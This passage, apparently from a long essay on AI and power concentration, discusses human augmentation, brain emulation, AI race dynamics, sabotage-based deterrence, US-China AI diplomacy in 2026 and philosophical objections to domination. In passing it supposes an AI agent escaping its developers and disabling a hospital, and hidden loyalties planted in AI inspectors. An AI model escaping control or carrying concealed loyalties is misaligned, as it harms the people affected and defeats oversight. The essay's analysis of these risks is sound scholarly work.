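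On this view, humans can't lose power to machines because the machines aren't a separate group. Kurzweil regards the merged beings as human, since they grow out of human civilisation. But suppose that the biological and machine parts of a mind begin with equal capacity and that the machine part doubles every year. After ten years, the biological part supplies less than 0.1 percent of the total. If the machine part had goals of its own, the person would be in much the same position as someone with a badly aligned AI system outside her head. Merging would therefore still require a solution to alignment.

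### De Garis and the war over enhancement

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the same technologies to lead to slaughter. In *The Artilect War*, a 2005 book that he summarised in a paper with the same title, he predicts that humanity will divide into three camps over "artilects" (artificial intellects), godlike machines with trillions of trillions of times a human's mental capacity. The Cosmists want to build artilects and see it as something like a religious duty. The Terrans want to forbid them because the machines might exterminate humanity as pests. The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

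Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by letting everybody become an artilect. De Garis thinks this would make it worse, since a Terran would see little difference between a machine and a person whose brain was almost entirely machine. The Terrans would also know they had to act before their opponents became too intelligent to defeat. He expects them to seize power and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, who will have prepared to fight back. He expects the war to come late in this century and kill billions.

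The number of deaths is the weakest part of the forecast. De Garis extrapolates it from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three exceptionally large wars can't establish a trend, and more than eighty years have passed without a larger one. He also expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, which didn't happen. He calculates an artilect's superiority from raw processing speed, while admitting that supercomputers nearly as fast as the brain were far from intelligent. His Terrans start by taking over a world government that he merely assumes will exist by mid-century.

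His evidence that people will take sides is a show of hands at his own lectures, where 40 to 60 percent of the audience usually favoured building artilects. Yet he reports that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people are unlikely to fight a war of extermination. The camps might also separate peacefully. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that the machines could go into space and leave Earth alone, at least for some time.

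De Garis's argument about timing is better than his arithmetic. People who fear augmented humans have a reason to act early, even if augmented humans mean no harm. Augmentation may therefore fail as a compromise between people who want superintelligence and people who don't.

### One upload or many

Bostrom and Robin Hanson imagine opposite results from whole-brain emulation. Bostrom's "transcending upload" is a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. The upload might first get more computing power and run faster, then streamline its own design and use its greater intelligence to find further improvements. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed near the human level. It could then invent new technologies and, if it chose, stop anybody else from uploading, so that the future would reflect the preferences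 of one egoist.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a crowded economy of brain emulations, or "ems". He assumes that engineers will be able to copy brains long before they understand them, so they can make only small adjustments and no em can redesign itself into a superintelligence. Employers copy the most productive workers, and competition pushes most wages down to no more than about four times the cost of running an em. Most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. The clans form shifting coalitions that may dominate the politics of em cities and firms. The economy doubles every few weeks because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines.

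A post at Econlib (2016) objected that such growth was an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacked extraordinary evidence. But his argument against a single ruler depends less on the growth rate than on how hard it is to improve brains, which nobody knows because no emulated human brain exists to experiment on.

Hanson also explains how the order of inventions would affect the number of competitors. If computing power arrives last, people can see emulation coming, and many can take part. If scanning arrives last, a narrower group begins. If a good model of how brain cells work arrives last, the start is narrow and unexpected. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data for building models a more fundamental obstacle than hardware. By Hanson's reasoning, this makes a narrow start more likely, which gives Bostrom's worry some support.

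In Hanson's world, ordinary humans are not among the many holders of power. They can't earn wages, though those who own property get rich quickly. He compares them to today's retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. Power can therefore stay with human-like minds while nearly all humans have none.

### Who gets the newest upgrade

Genetic selection would be the hardest upgrade to monopolise, because many other clinics could copy the method during the two decades it would take the first children to grow up. An implant maker has more control, since it can improve the software without further surgery and may be able to reuse what it learns from one brain in another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to another, leaving 99 percent of it unchanged, and the model still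 outperformed the second participant's usual system. Such a company could send the best version to everyone or reserve it for the company's owners, and a dissatisfied customer would need another operation to switch supplier.

With emulation, being first could matter far more. Hanson expects emulations to run at up to perhaps a million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. An emulation that ran at 1,000 times human speed would experience 83 years in a month. If its nearest rival started a month later at the same speed, the first would have had a lifetime to plan how to stop it. It would still need other people's factories and laboratories, which run at their usual pace, and it would have to pay for 1,000 times as much hardware as an emulation running at human speed.

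Hanson also expects ems to lose their competitive edge within a few subjective centuries, because minds become less flexible with experience. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through three centuries in less than four months. It could restart from an earlier copy of itself, but that copy would lack everything it had learned since. This would limit a lone upload unless it found a way to keep its mind flexible. Bostrom has this sort of redesign in mind, but Hanson doubts it.

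### Can biology keep pace with software?

Biological enhancement almost certainly can't keep pace with AI. A century allows about four generations of selected children, whereas developers already release new AI models within months of one another. Implant software can be updated more quickly, but the neurons it connects to stay the same. Only emulation would give human minds the advantages of software, and even an emulation would carry the design of a brain that evolved for other purposes, while developers can redesign an AI system from scratch.

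Whether AI or ems arrive first may matter more than their final speeds. Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared. Ten years after his book, AI is advancing quickly while the largest brain mapped completely is a fly's, so AI now looks much more likely to come first. A superintelligence could perhaps finish the work on emulation, but whoever controlled it would then decide who got uploaded, and augmentation would extend the power of existing rulers. Governments would probably have to hold AI back for decades for augmentation to protect everyone else. Enhanced scientists could use that time to work on alignment, and this seems a more realistic hope than an endless race between people and machines.

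### Would altered people represent everyone else?

De Garis claims in Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis* that a single grain of sand, engineered atom by atom, could far outcompute a human brain. He thinks a baby with such a grain in its brain would no longer be human. That conclusion is hasty, since the child might still love its parents and fear death. Hanson likewise expects ems (emulated human brains) to inherit the usual range of human desires.

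The first people to take an upgrade wouldn't be representative of humanity. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most ems (brain emulations) would descend from a few hundred unusually productive people, and that he was already too old to have a chance. His ems are workaholics, and most are short-lived copies whose clans see deletion as something like forgetting an afternoon. Selection could change them further. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes a scenario in which uploaded people make many copies of themselves and evolution leads to an outcome most people would find highly undesirable.

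Being able to remove a ruler may matter more than whether the ruler resembles the people ruled. Many voters accept a representative who is richer or better educated than they are because they can vote her out. An enhanced ruler who doesn't age, needs no doctor and thinks a thousand times faster would share fewer of their interests, which would make the power to remove him more important but also harder to use. He might remember being an ordinary person, but that wouldn't give anyone else a say in whether he stays in power.

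### One person, a million copies

Copying also makes it hard to say what a fair vote is. Suppose 10 million people hold a referendum and 5.2 million of them are against the proposal. One supporter, now an emulation, makes a million copies of himself, which he could delete the next day. Each copy votes, and the proposal passes by 5.8 million to 5.2 million, although no one has changed their mind.

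Giving each original person one vote, however many copies exist, would stop people from gaining votes in a referendum by copying themselves. But after thirty years, a million copies of one person may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and it would be hard to justify giving them one vote between them. If each copy could vote after a waiting period of eighteen years, the rule would have to specify whether to count calendar years or the years the copy experiences. If experienced years count, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed could qualify in less than a week. If calendar years count, a copy running at a thousandth of human speed could qualify after less than a week of experience.

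Hanson agrees that "one em one vote works badly", and suggests weighting votes by speed, although this would require intrusive monitoring. A million copies at a thousandth of human speed would then have 1,000 votes, the same as one copy at 1,000 times human speed, so dividing the same hardware among more copies would gain no votes. But because the cost of running a copy rises in proportion to its speed, the rule comes close to giving votes to whoever buys the most hardware. Fixed shares for groups, like those Forethought proposes for countries in a coalition, would keep the copies from outvoting everyone else, but would settle each group's power in advance. A limit on copying would treat people more equally, though Hanson thinks it would need strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage.

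A person with a million copies might be able to take power in a coup instead of winning elections. Adding plotters makes a coup riskier only if they decide independently. If the plotters are fresh copies of one person who all decide alike, and that person has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 95 percent, whether there are a hundred copies or a million.

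## Whether several holders of superintelligence would be stable or at war

Two governments or several companies could build superintelligence within months of each other, and each might be strong enough to defend itself against the rest. This would be a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can overrule the others. If it lasted, the argument's third premise would be false, and no single ruler, human or machine, would decide the long-run future.

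Many people would find that reassuring, but it leaves three questions open. Is the race that leads there dangerous in itself? Would several powers with superintelligence keep the peace? If they did, could their competition still push the future somewhere none of them wanted? The answers may differ, since a reckless race could end in disaster even if the balance after it would have been stable.

### What a race does to safety

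*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

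Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must take less care than s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's care is no greater than

s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can manage a care level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a care level of 0.5, and if it falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution. Reducing enmity can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the lead.

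Extra teams can add to the danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information can also add to the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. This weakens the case for using openness to make the race safer, but the teams in the model can't make agreements, and in reality openness may make agreements possible. The model also assumes that every team understands the risk, and a team that didn't believe in the danger would take even less care.

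Current leads in AI seem short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If he is right, an American company that slows down risks losing its place to an American rival well before it loses it to a Chinese one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

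### Racing to win, and the case that it defeats itself

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to overpower everyone else, so they conclude that their own side must win the race. Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine as holding that the winner could then stop every other AI programme, by threats or by force. Some proponents hope to avoid force by having a coalition of democracies get ahead and use its position to persuade other countries not to build the technology. But they treat China as a serious contender and don't confidently predict that the coalition would win. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it.

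In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence fails on its own assumptions. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner overwhelming power and that governments know this. A rival government would then see losing the race as a threat to its existence, and might go to war to avoid it. The racers would also have less time to learn how to control superintelligence. If the winner did keep control, the people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democratic ones that the race was meant to protect.

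Katzke and Futerman therefore regard the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. The following payoffs to one state, which are invented, illustrate this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when q is above 50 percent, so anything that helps each side check on the other can lead both to hold back. But if a state expects a safe and complete victory from racing alone, and so values that outcome at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does.

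Much of the dispute is about whether that number should be 3 or 5. Katzke and Futerman make a good case for 3, because the doctrine's supporters can't claim that the winner would gain everything and also expect rivals to let them win. Their argument helps a government less if it is sure its rival will race, because racing is the better response to racing in the table. That government also needs evidence that its rival would stop.

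### Why a declining power might attack first

War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of the spoils would usually leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing can't make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is stronger. Its rival may then start a preventive war now to avoid being at the stronger state's mercy later.

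In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. A war leaves each side 0.1 worse off, and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is declining but has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, so it expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 from fighting.

If the declining power keeps the peace, it can get at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising power need only give it what it could gain by fighting then. If its chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent, that is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, after subtracting the loss from fighting. Peace is then worth at most 1.0, which is less than the 1.1 it expects from attacking in the first period, so it attacks. If its chance falls only to 40 percent, it can still demand 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1.3, so a deal is possible. The declining power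 attacks if its future chance of winning is below 20 percent.

In the first case, the rising power expects only 0.7 from war, so an agreement that gave it 0.8 and the declining power 1.2 would make each better off by 0.1. But the rising power would then have to hand over 0.2 in the second period, when its rival could no longer force it to. The result depends on the assumption that the rising power cannot commit to this in advance. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) showed more generally that bargaining can break down in this way when power shifts far and fast enough.

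An intelligence explosion could produce that kind of shift. A government that expected its rival's AI to make its armed forces useless within a year would expect almost no chance of winning a later war. De Garis's forecast follows the same logic, since opponents of godlike machines attack before their enemies become too intelligent to defeat.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a proponent of the dominance doctrine, wants to offer China a deal to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. Amadori and colleagues quote his proposal that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the technology. This is a sensible attempt to leave the loser with something, but it has the weakness that Fearon described, because China would have to trust the promise for as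 long as American superiority lasted. An earlier offer would have to be more generous, but it could include arrangements the leader would find hard to undo, such as joint control of the chips.

A leader can be the declining power too. If it expects its lead to disappear within a year, it could have a reason to attack now, while its chance of winning a war is highest. A follower that expects never to catch up could also have a reason to attack early.

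Very destructive weapons weaken these reasons. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting in the example, war would be worth 0.9 to the declining power and peace could still give it 1.0, so it would not attack. This is partly why nuclear-armed states have been so cautious with each other, and it is why the effect of AI on nuclear arsenals matters so much. The danger would be greatest if a state believed that its weapons still worked today but would not work next year. That belief might be wrong, and the state would then start a war over a shift in power that was never going to happen.

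### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state could begin with spying and with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and could bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

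The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness, which Jason Ross Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. Sabotage only works before the rival has succeeded, so the saboteur has to know how close the rival is. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are learning, and an advance in methods might not need any new buildings.

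Even good spying would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one large training run in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognise 90 percent of the real bids but also mistake 10 percent of ordinary runs for bids. Only about a third of their warnings would be correct. If a government sabotaged every run its spies warned about, about two thirds of its targets would be ordinary research, and its rival would probably not excuse the mistakes.

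The saboteur also has to decide when to act. If it acts too early, the rival will have done little to justify an attack, and the sabotage may delay the rival only briefly. Waiting for proof may leave it too late, especially since reports take time to arrive. If a rival's AI doubles in capability every month and reports arrive two months late, the system is already four times as capable as reported. By then its developers may have copied it to other sites, so that destroying one data centre would achieve little, or they may be using it to defend their networks.

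Escalation is the most worrying problem. A cyberattack on a training run might pass as an ordinary technical failure, but a missile strike on the territory of a nuclear power is an act of war. No government can be sure which attacks its rival would treat as acts of war, because nobody has experience of attacks on AI projects. A leading state that expected sabotage might also move its data centres underground. The follower would then have to attack before the work was finished, which again creates an incentive for preventive war.

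Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that the threat exists whether or not anybody approves of it, so governments should manage it. They are right about that, and even an unreliable threat can have some effect, since a company may hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data centre that a rival state might wreck. But sabotage often fails and often hits the wrong target, so the threat of it is a poor basis for a lasting peace. Sabotage could also postpone the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but it would not help anyone solve it. Wang himself, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

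### Whether the balance would last

If several powers reach superintelligence without a war, peace among them would then have to last for a very long time. The number of powers matters because any pair might fight. Two powers form one pair, five form ten and ten form 45. If each pair has a 0.1 percent chance of going to war in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war in a century is about 10 percent with two powers, 63 percent with five and 99 percent with ten.

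This calculation treats every pair as equally hostile and leaves out alliances, which can make an attack too risky to try. Not every war would be decisive either. But over thousands of years, even a low risk of decisive war would probably leave the world with a single ruler, unless something kept reducing the risk.

The end of rapid technological change might reduce the risk of war. In the bargaining model, war comes from a large shift in power. If all the powers eventually discovered nearly everything useful that physics allows, such shifts would become rarer, and so would the reasons for preventive war. The most dangerous time would be the period of fast progress beforehand. A multipolar world that survived that period might be fairly stable, particularly if defence is easier than attack, as it may be between star systems.

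Fast progress would also leave less time to manage a crisis. Technological change at ten times the usual speed is a little like normal change in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an imaginary, sped-up history in which President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

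Leaders could let AI systems respond for them. These systems would keep up, and they might be better than tired officials at recognising a false alarm. But two automated militaries could also escalate a misunderstanding before any human knew about it. Each side would be afraid to slow its own system down while the other's stayed fast, so competition would push both to give up human judgement.

### When competition steers the future

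Peace would not necessarily give anyone control over the direction of civilisation. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) explains how space colonisation could leave nobody in control. Suppose many independent groups of colonists spread outwards from Earth and nobody can make rules for all of them. At each new star, a group chooses how long to stay, how much of the local material to use and how many ships to launch. The groups that reach the next stars first will be those whose choices favoured speed. After many such steps, nearly everyone at the frontier will descend from the groups that expanded fastest, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

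For example, suppose two groups have ships that travel at half the speed of light between stars ten light years apart, so each trip takes 20 years. One group strips each system of its resources and launches new ships after 100 years. The other builds a lasting society and launches after 1,000 years. Crossing 1,000 light years takes 100 steps, which is 12,000 years for the first group at 120 years per step and 102,000 years for the second at 1,020 years per step. The second group would find almost every system it reached already stripped by the first.

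The race can lead to this result even if no group is greedy or likes it. A group can still devote resources to art or children, but it will fall behind if it does. Hanson's argument needs few assumptions about the colonists' technology or original values, which makes it more convincing than most predictions about the distant future. But he does assume that the groups can't protect resources they haven't reached yet. A singleton could forbid the race, and so could a treaty that bound every group wherever it went.

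The amount the race would waste is less clear. If a probe that uses few resources can already travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, burning a whole planet to go faster would add at most another 1 percent. The waste would then depend on whether colonists could gain much by launching more ships or leaving sooner, and it might be small compared with a star system's total resources. Selection could still change who the colonists were, because beings that cared about anything other than expansion would be rare at the frontier.

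Competition could drive gradual disempowerment on Earth in much the same way. A multipolar world can therefore be outside anyone's control even if it is peaceful and has no dictator.

### Agreements that bind

Advanced AI could also solve the problem at the centre of the bargaining model. If the rising power could make a binding promise to hand over 0.2 in the second period, the declining power would have no reason to attack. Automated forces built so that they can't break a treaty would make such a promise possible, because they would not carry out an order to invade and a rival could know this in advance.

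AI might also help with inspections. States dislike letting foreign inspectors into secret sites because the inspectors remember what they see. Two rivals could instead build an AI inspector together, let it examine every record in a data centre, allow it to report only whether the site had broken the rules, and then delete it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention AI-assisted inspections as a way to make deterrence more stable, but inspections of this kind could go further and replace the threat of sabotage with a limit on what each side builds.

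Both ideas need abilities that nobody has yet. Each side would have to be certain that the other had not planted a hidden loyalty in the inspector or the army, and researchers can't yet give that assurance even for a single company's models. The host country might also show the inspector false records or keep a second data centre somewhere else. Chips would be easier to check than software, since advanced chips come from only a few factories and use a lot of electricity. If reliable inspectors become available only after the intelligence explosion, it will be too late for them to prevent a war over who gets there first.

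Two dictators might also use a binding agreement to guarantee each other's rule, leaving their subjects no way out. If neither side could ever withdraw from an agreement, the agreement would become the highest authority on the matters it covered. The powers would then have moved some way towards a singleton, through bargaining instead of conquest.

### Diplomacy between the United States and China in 2026

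The two governments are not close to such an agreement, but they have started talking. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, particularly wanted to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. This is a natural place for rivals to start, because neither gains if a criminal group obtains those models.

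After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, though the ministry was less enthusiastic than Trump about the name. The announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

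A channel like this could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped its developers and shut down a hospital in the other country, the victims might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation would help. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. An incident channel also wouldn't solve the problem of promises, because a rival would learn from it what has gone wrong, but not what the owner of a working system intends to do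 with it.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be broader than the 2024 understanding, but VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it. In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

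Even a written rule would be difficult to check. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may not really be making the decision, though he is involved in it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations.

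The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a very warm summit that produced promises of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On 1 December the Pentagon's top policy official, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", though it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

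Reassurance like Colby's is useful, but Fearon's argument implies that a rival will discount it. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which may give American companies more time to be careful, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that their position will only get worse. Modest military contacts could help in the meantime. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington in early November to discuss communication in a crisis, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. A planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

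### Attempts to slow the race

Some of the racers say they want to slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

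In the terms of the race model, Anthropic gave up part of its lead to be more careful. Its six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about a quarter to an eighth of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to the Ukrainian site UA.News in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

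Anthropic's delay is also hard for anyone else to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is safe to resume. The newsletter accepts that something probably was delayed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs better evidence. In the trust dilemma, a pause that others can't verify does little to raise their estimate of q.

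Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out his principles for legislation, including a proposal to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would come at the point where a short lead could start to grow by itself. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded with a different plan, a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that they did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

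Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this puts Anthropic in an uncomfortable position, because a company that stays at the front to set a good example also gives everyone else a reason to move faster. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down.

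Competing companies may not be able to agree to slow down, because a court could treat the agreement as illegal collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law that applied to every American developer would avoid this problem and protect a careful company from its domestic rivals. It would not bind China, and President Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

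## Why such control is judged disturbing, and who disagrees

The argument's sixth premise is that unchecked control over the long-run future would be bad, wrong, or both. People who find the prospect disturbing tend to give several reasons at once. These reasons need to be considered separately, because only some of them would still apply if the ruler were kind and clever.

### Living at another's mercy

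The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a kind ruler can still wrong the people he rules. One of his examples, in *Republicanism* (1997), is a slave whose master never beats him and rarely gives him orders. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because the master can start interfering whenever he likes, and he calls this condition domination. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the slave would have a good deal of it. A dominated person has good reason to flatter, hide grievances and keep guessing what the powerful person wants, even if that person never harms him.

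Anyone with a decisive and lasting advantage could interfere with everyone else at will, so on Pettit's view everyone else would be unfree, even if they lived well under a generous dictator. He thinks a law that citizens can contest and repeal limits what they do without dominating them, because they share control over the people who make it. A world republic with real elections could therefore leave its citizens free in his sense.

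Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, hold that the probability of interference is what matters, so a slave whose master is certain never to interfere seems to have lost nothing. This criticism matters more for AI than it did for slavery, because engineers might one day verify that a system will never harm anyone. Much then depends on the source of the certainty. If the ruler's machines would refuse a cruel order, they check his power, and Pettit can agree that there is less domination. But if the only guarantee is the ruler's good character, people depend on it staying good for as long as he rules, perhaps for a million years.

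The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible, because any large enough group of your neighbours could join forces and do what they liked to you. The best answer is probably that domination comes in degrees. A ruler with loyal machines dominates you more than your neighbours do, because such a ruler, unlike a mob, doesn't have to recruit people who may refuse.

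### Deciding for people who never agreed

Whoever takes control also decides for billions of people without asking them. Kokotajlo warned in September 2026 that even if AI companies learn to control superintelligent systems, those systems will obey "a tiny handful of people" (CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

Taken literally, a demand for everyone's consent would condemn every government in history. Hume compared the subject of an ordinary state to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The weaker demand that people have a continuing share in the decisions that govern them is more plausible. Jakobson argues in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?* that democracy rests on a right to decide what kind of society to live in, even though the decisions are often slow and contradictory. In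 *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should take it away.

Whether people consented to a government is a separate question from whether it dominates them. American occupiers largely wrote Japan's post-war constitution, with little consent from the Japanese, but it left them able to vote their governments out. A whole population might also vote to install a ruler it could never remove. He would dominate the voters despite their consent, and he would also dominate their grandchildren, who never consented.

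### Making a moral mistake permanent

A ruler may mean well and still have the wrong values. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gave two reasons to suspect that our society is doing something terrible without noticing: most past societies did, and there are many separate ways to go wrong. A society with a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 20 independent moral questions has only a 36 percent chance of being right on all of them.

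Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers factory farming as a possible example. The practice did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Past victims of cruelty and discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading, which chickens cannot do. Digital minds might not complain either if their designers made them enjoy their servitude.

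One such mistake could destroy most of the future's potential value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as a product of several factors. If one factor is 0.1 and the others are perfect, the future achieves only a tenth of its potential. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors in this model can't fall below zero, although people could easily create a future that was worse than nothing. The criticism is fair, and it makes a permanent mistake look more serious.

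MacAskill and Ord therefore want humanity to reach safety first and choose its ultimate goals only after long reflection. This advice assumes that open societies correct more errors than they introduce. Let a be the chance per century that an open society corrects a certain error, and b the chance that it later abandons the correct view. In the long run it will hold the correct view for a fraction of the time equal to

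a / (a + b)

If a is 2 percent and b is 1 percent, the society is right two thirds of the time. If b rises to 6 percent and a stays the same, the society is right only a quarter of the time, so a ruler with a 30 percent chance of being right would do better by fixing his view forever.

Nobody knows these rates, and the history of moral progress is less reassuring than it looks. As Forethought observes, values have by definition moved towards modern values, and people raised with those values will naturally call the change progress. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now admire more authoritarian values. The liberal trend may also have depended on an economy that needed educated workers. The better argument for staying open is that a society can still make a rule permanent later, when it knows more, but can't reverse the decision once it has locked itself in.

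### Power over descendants

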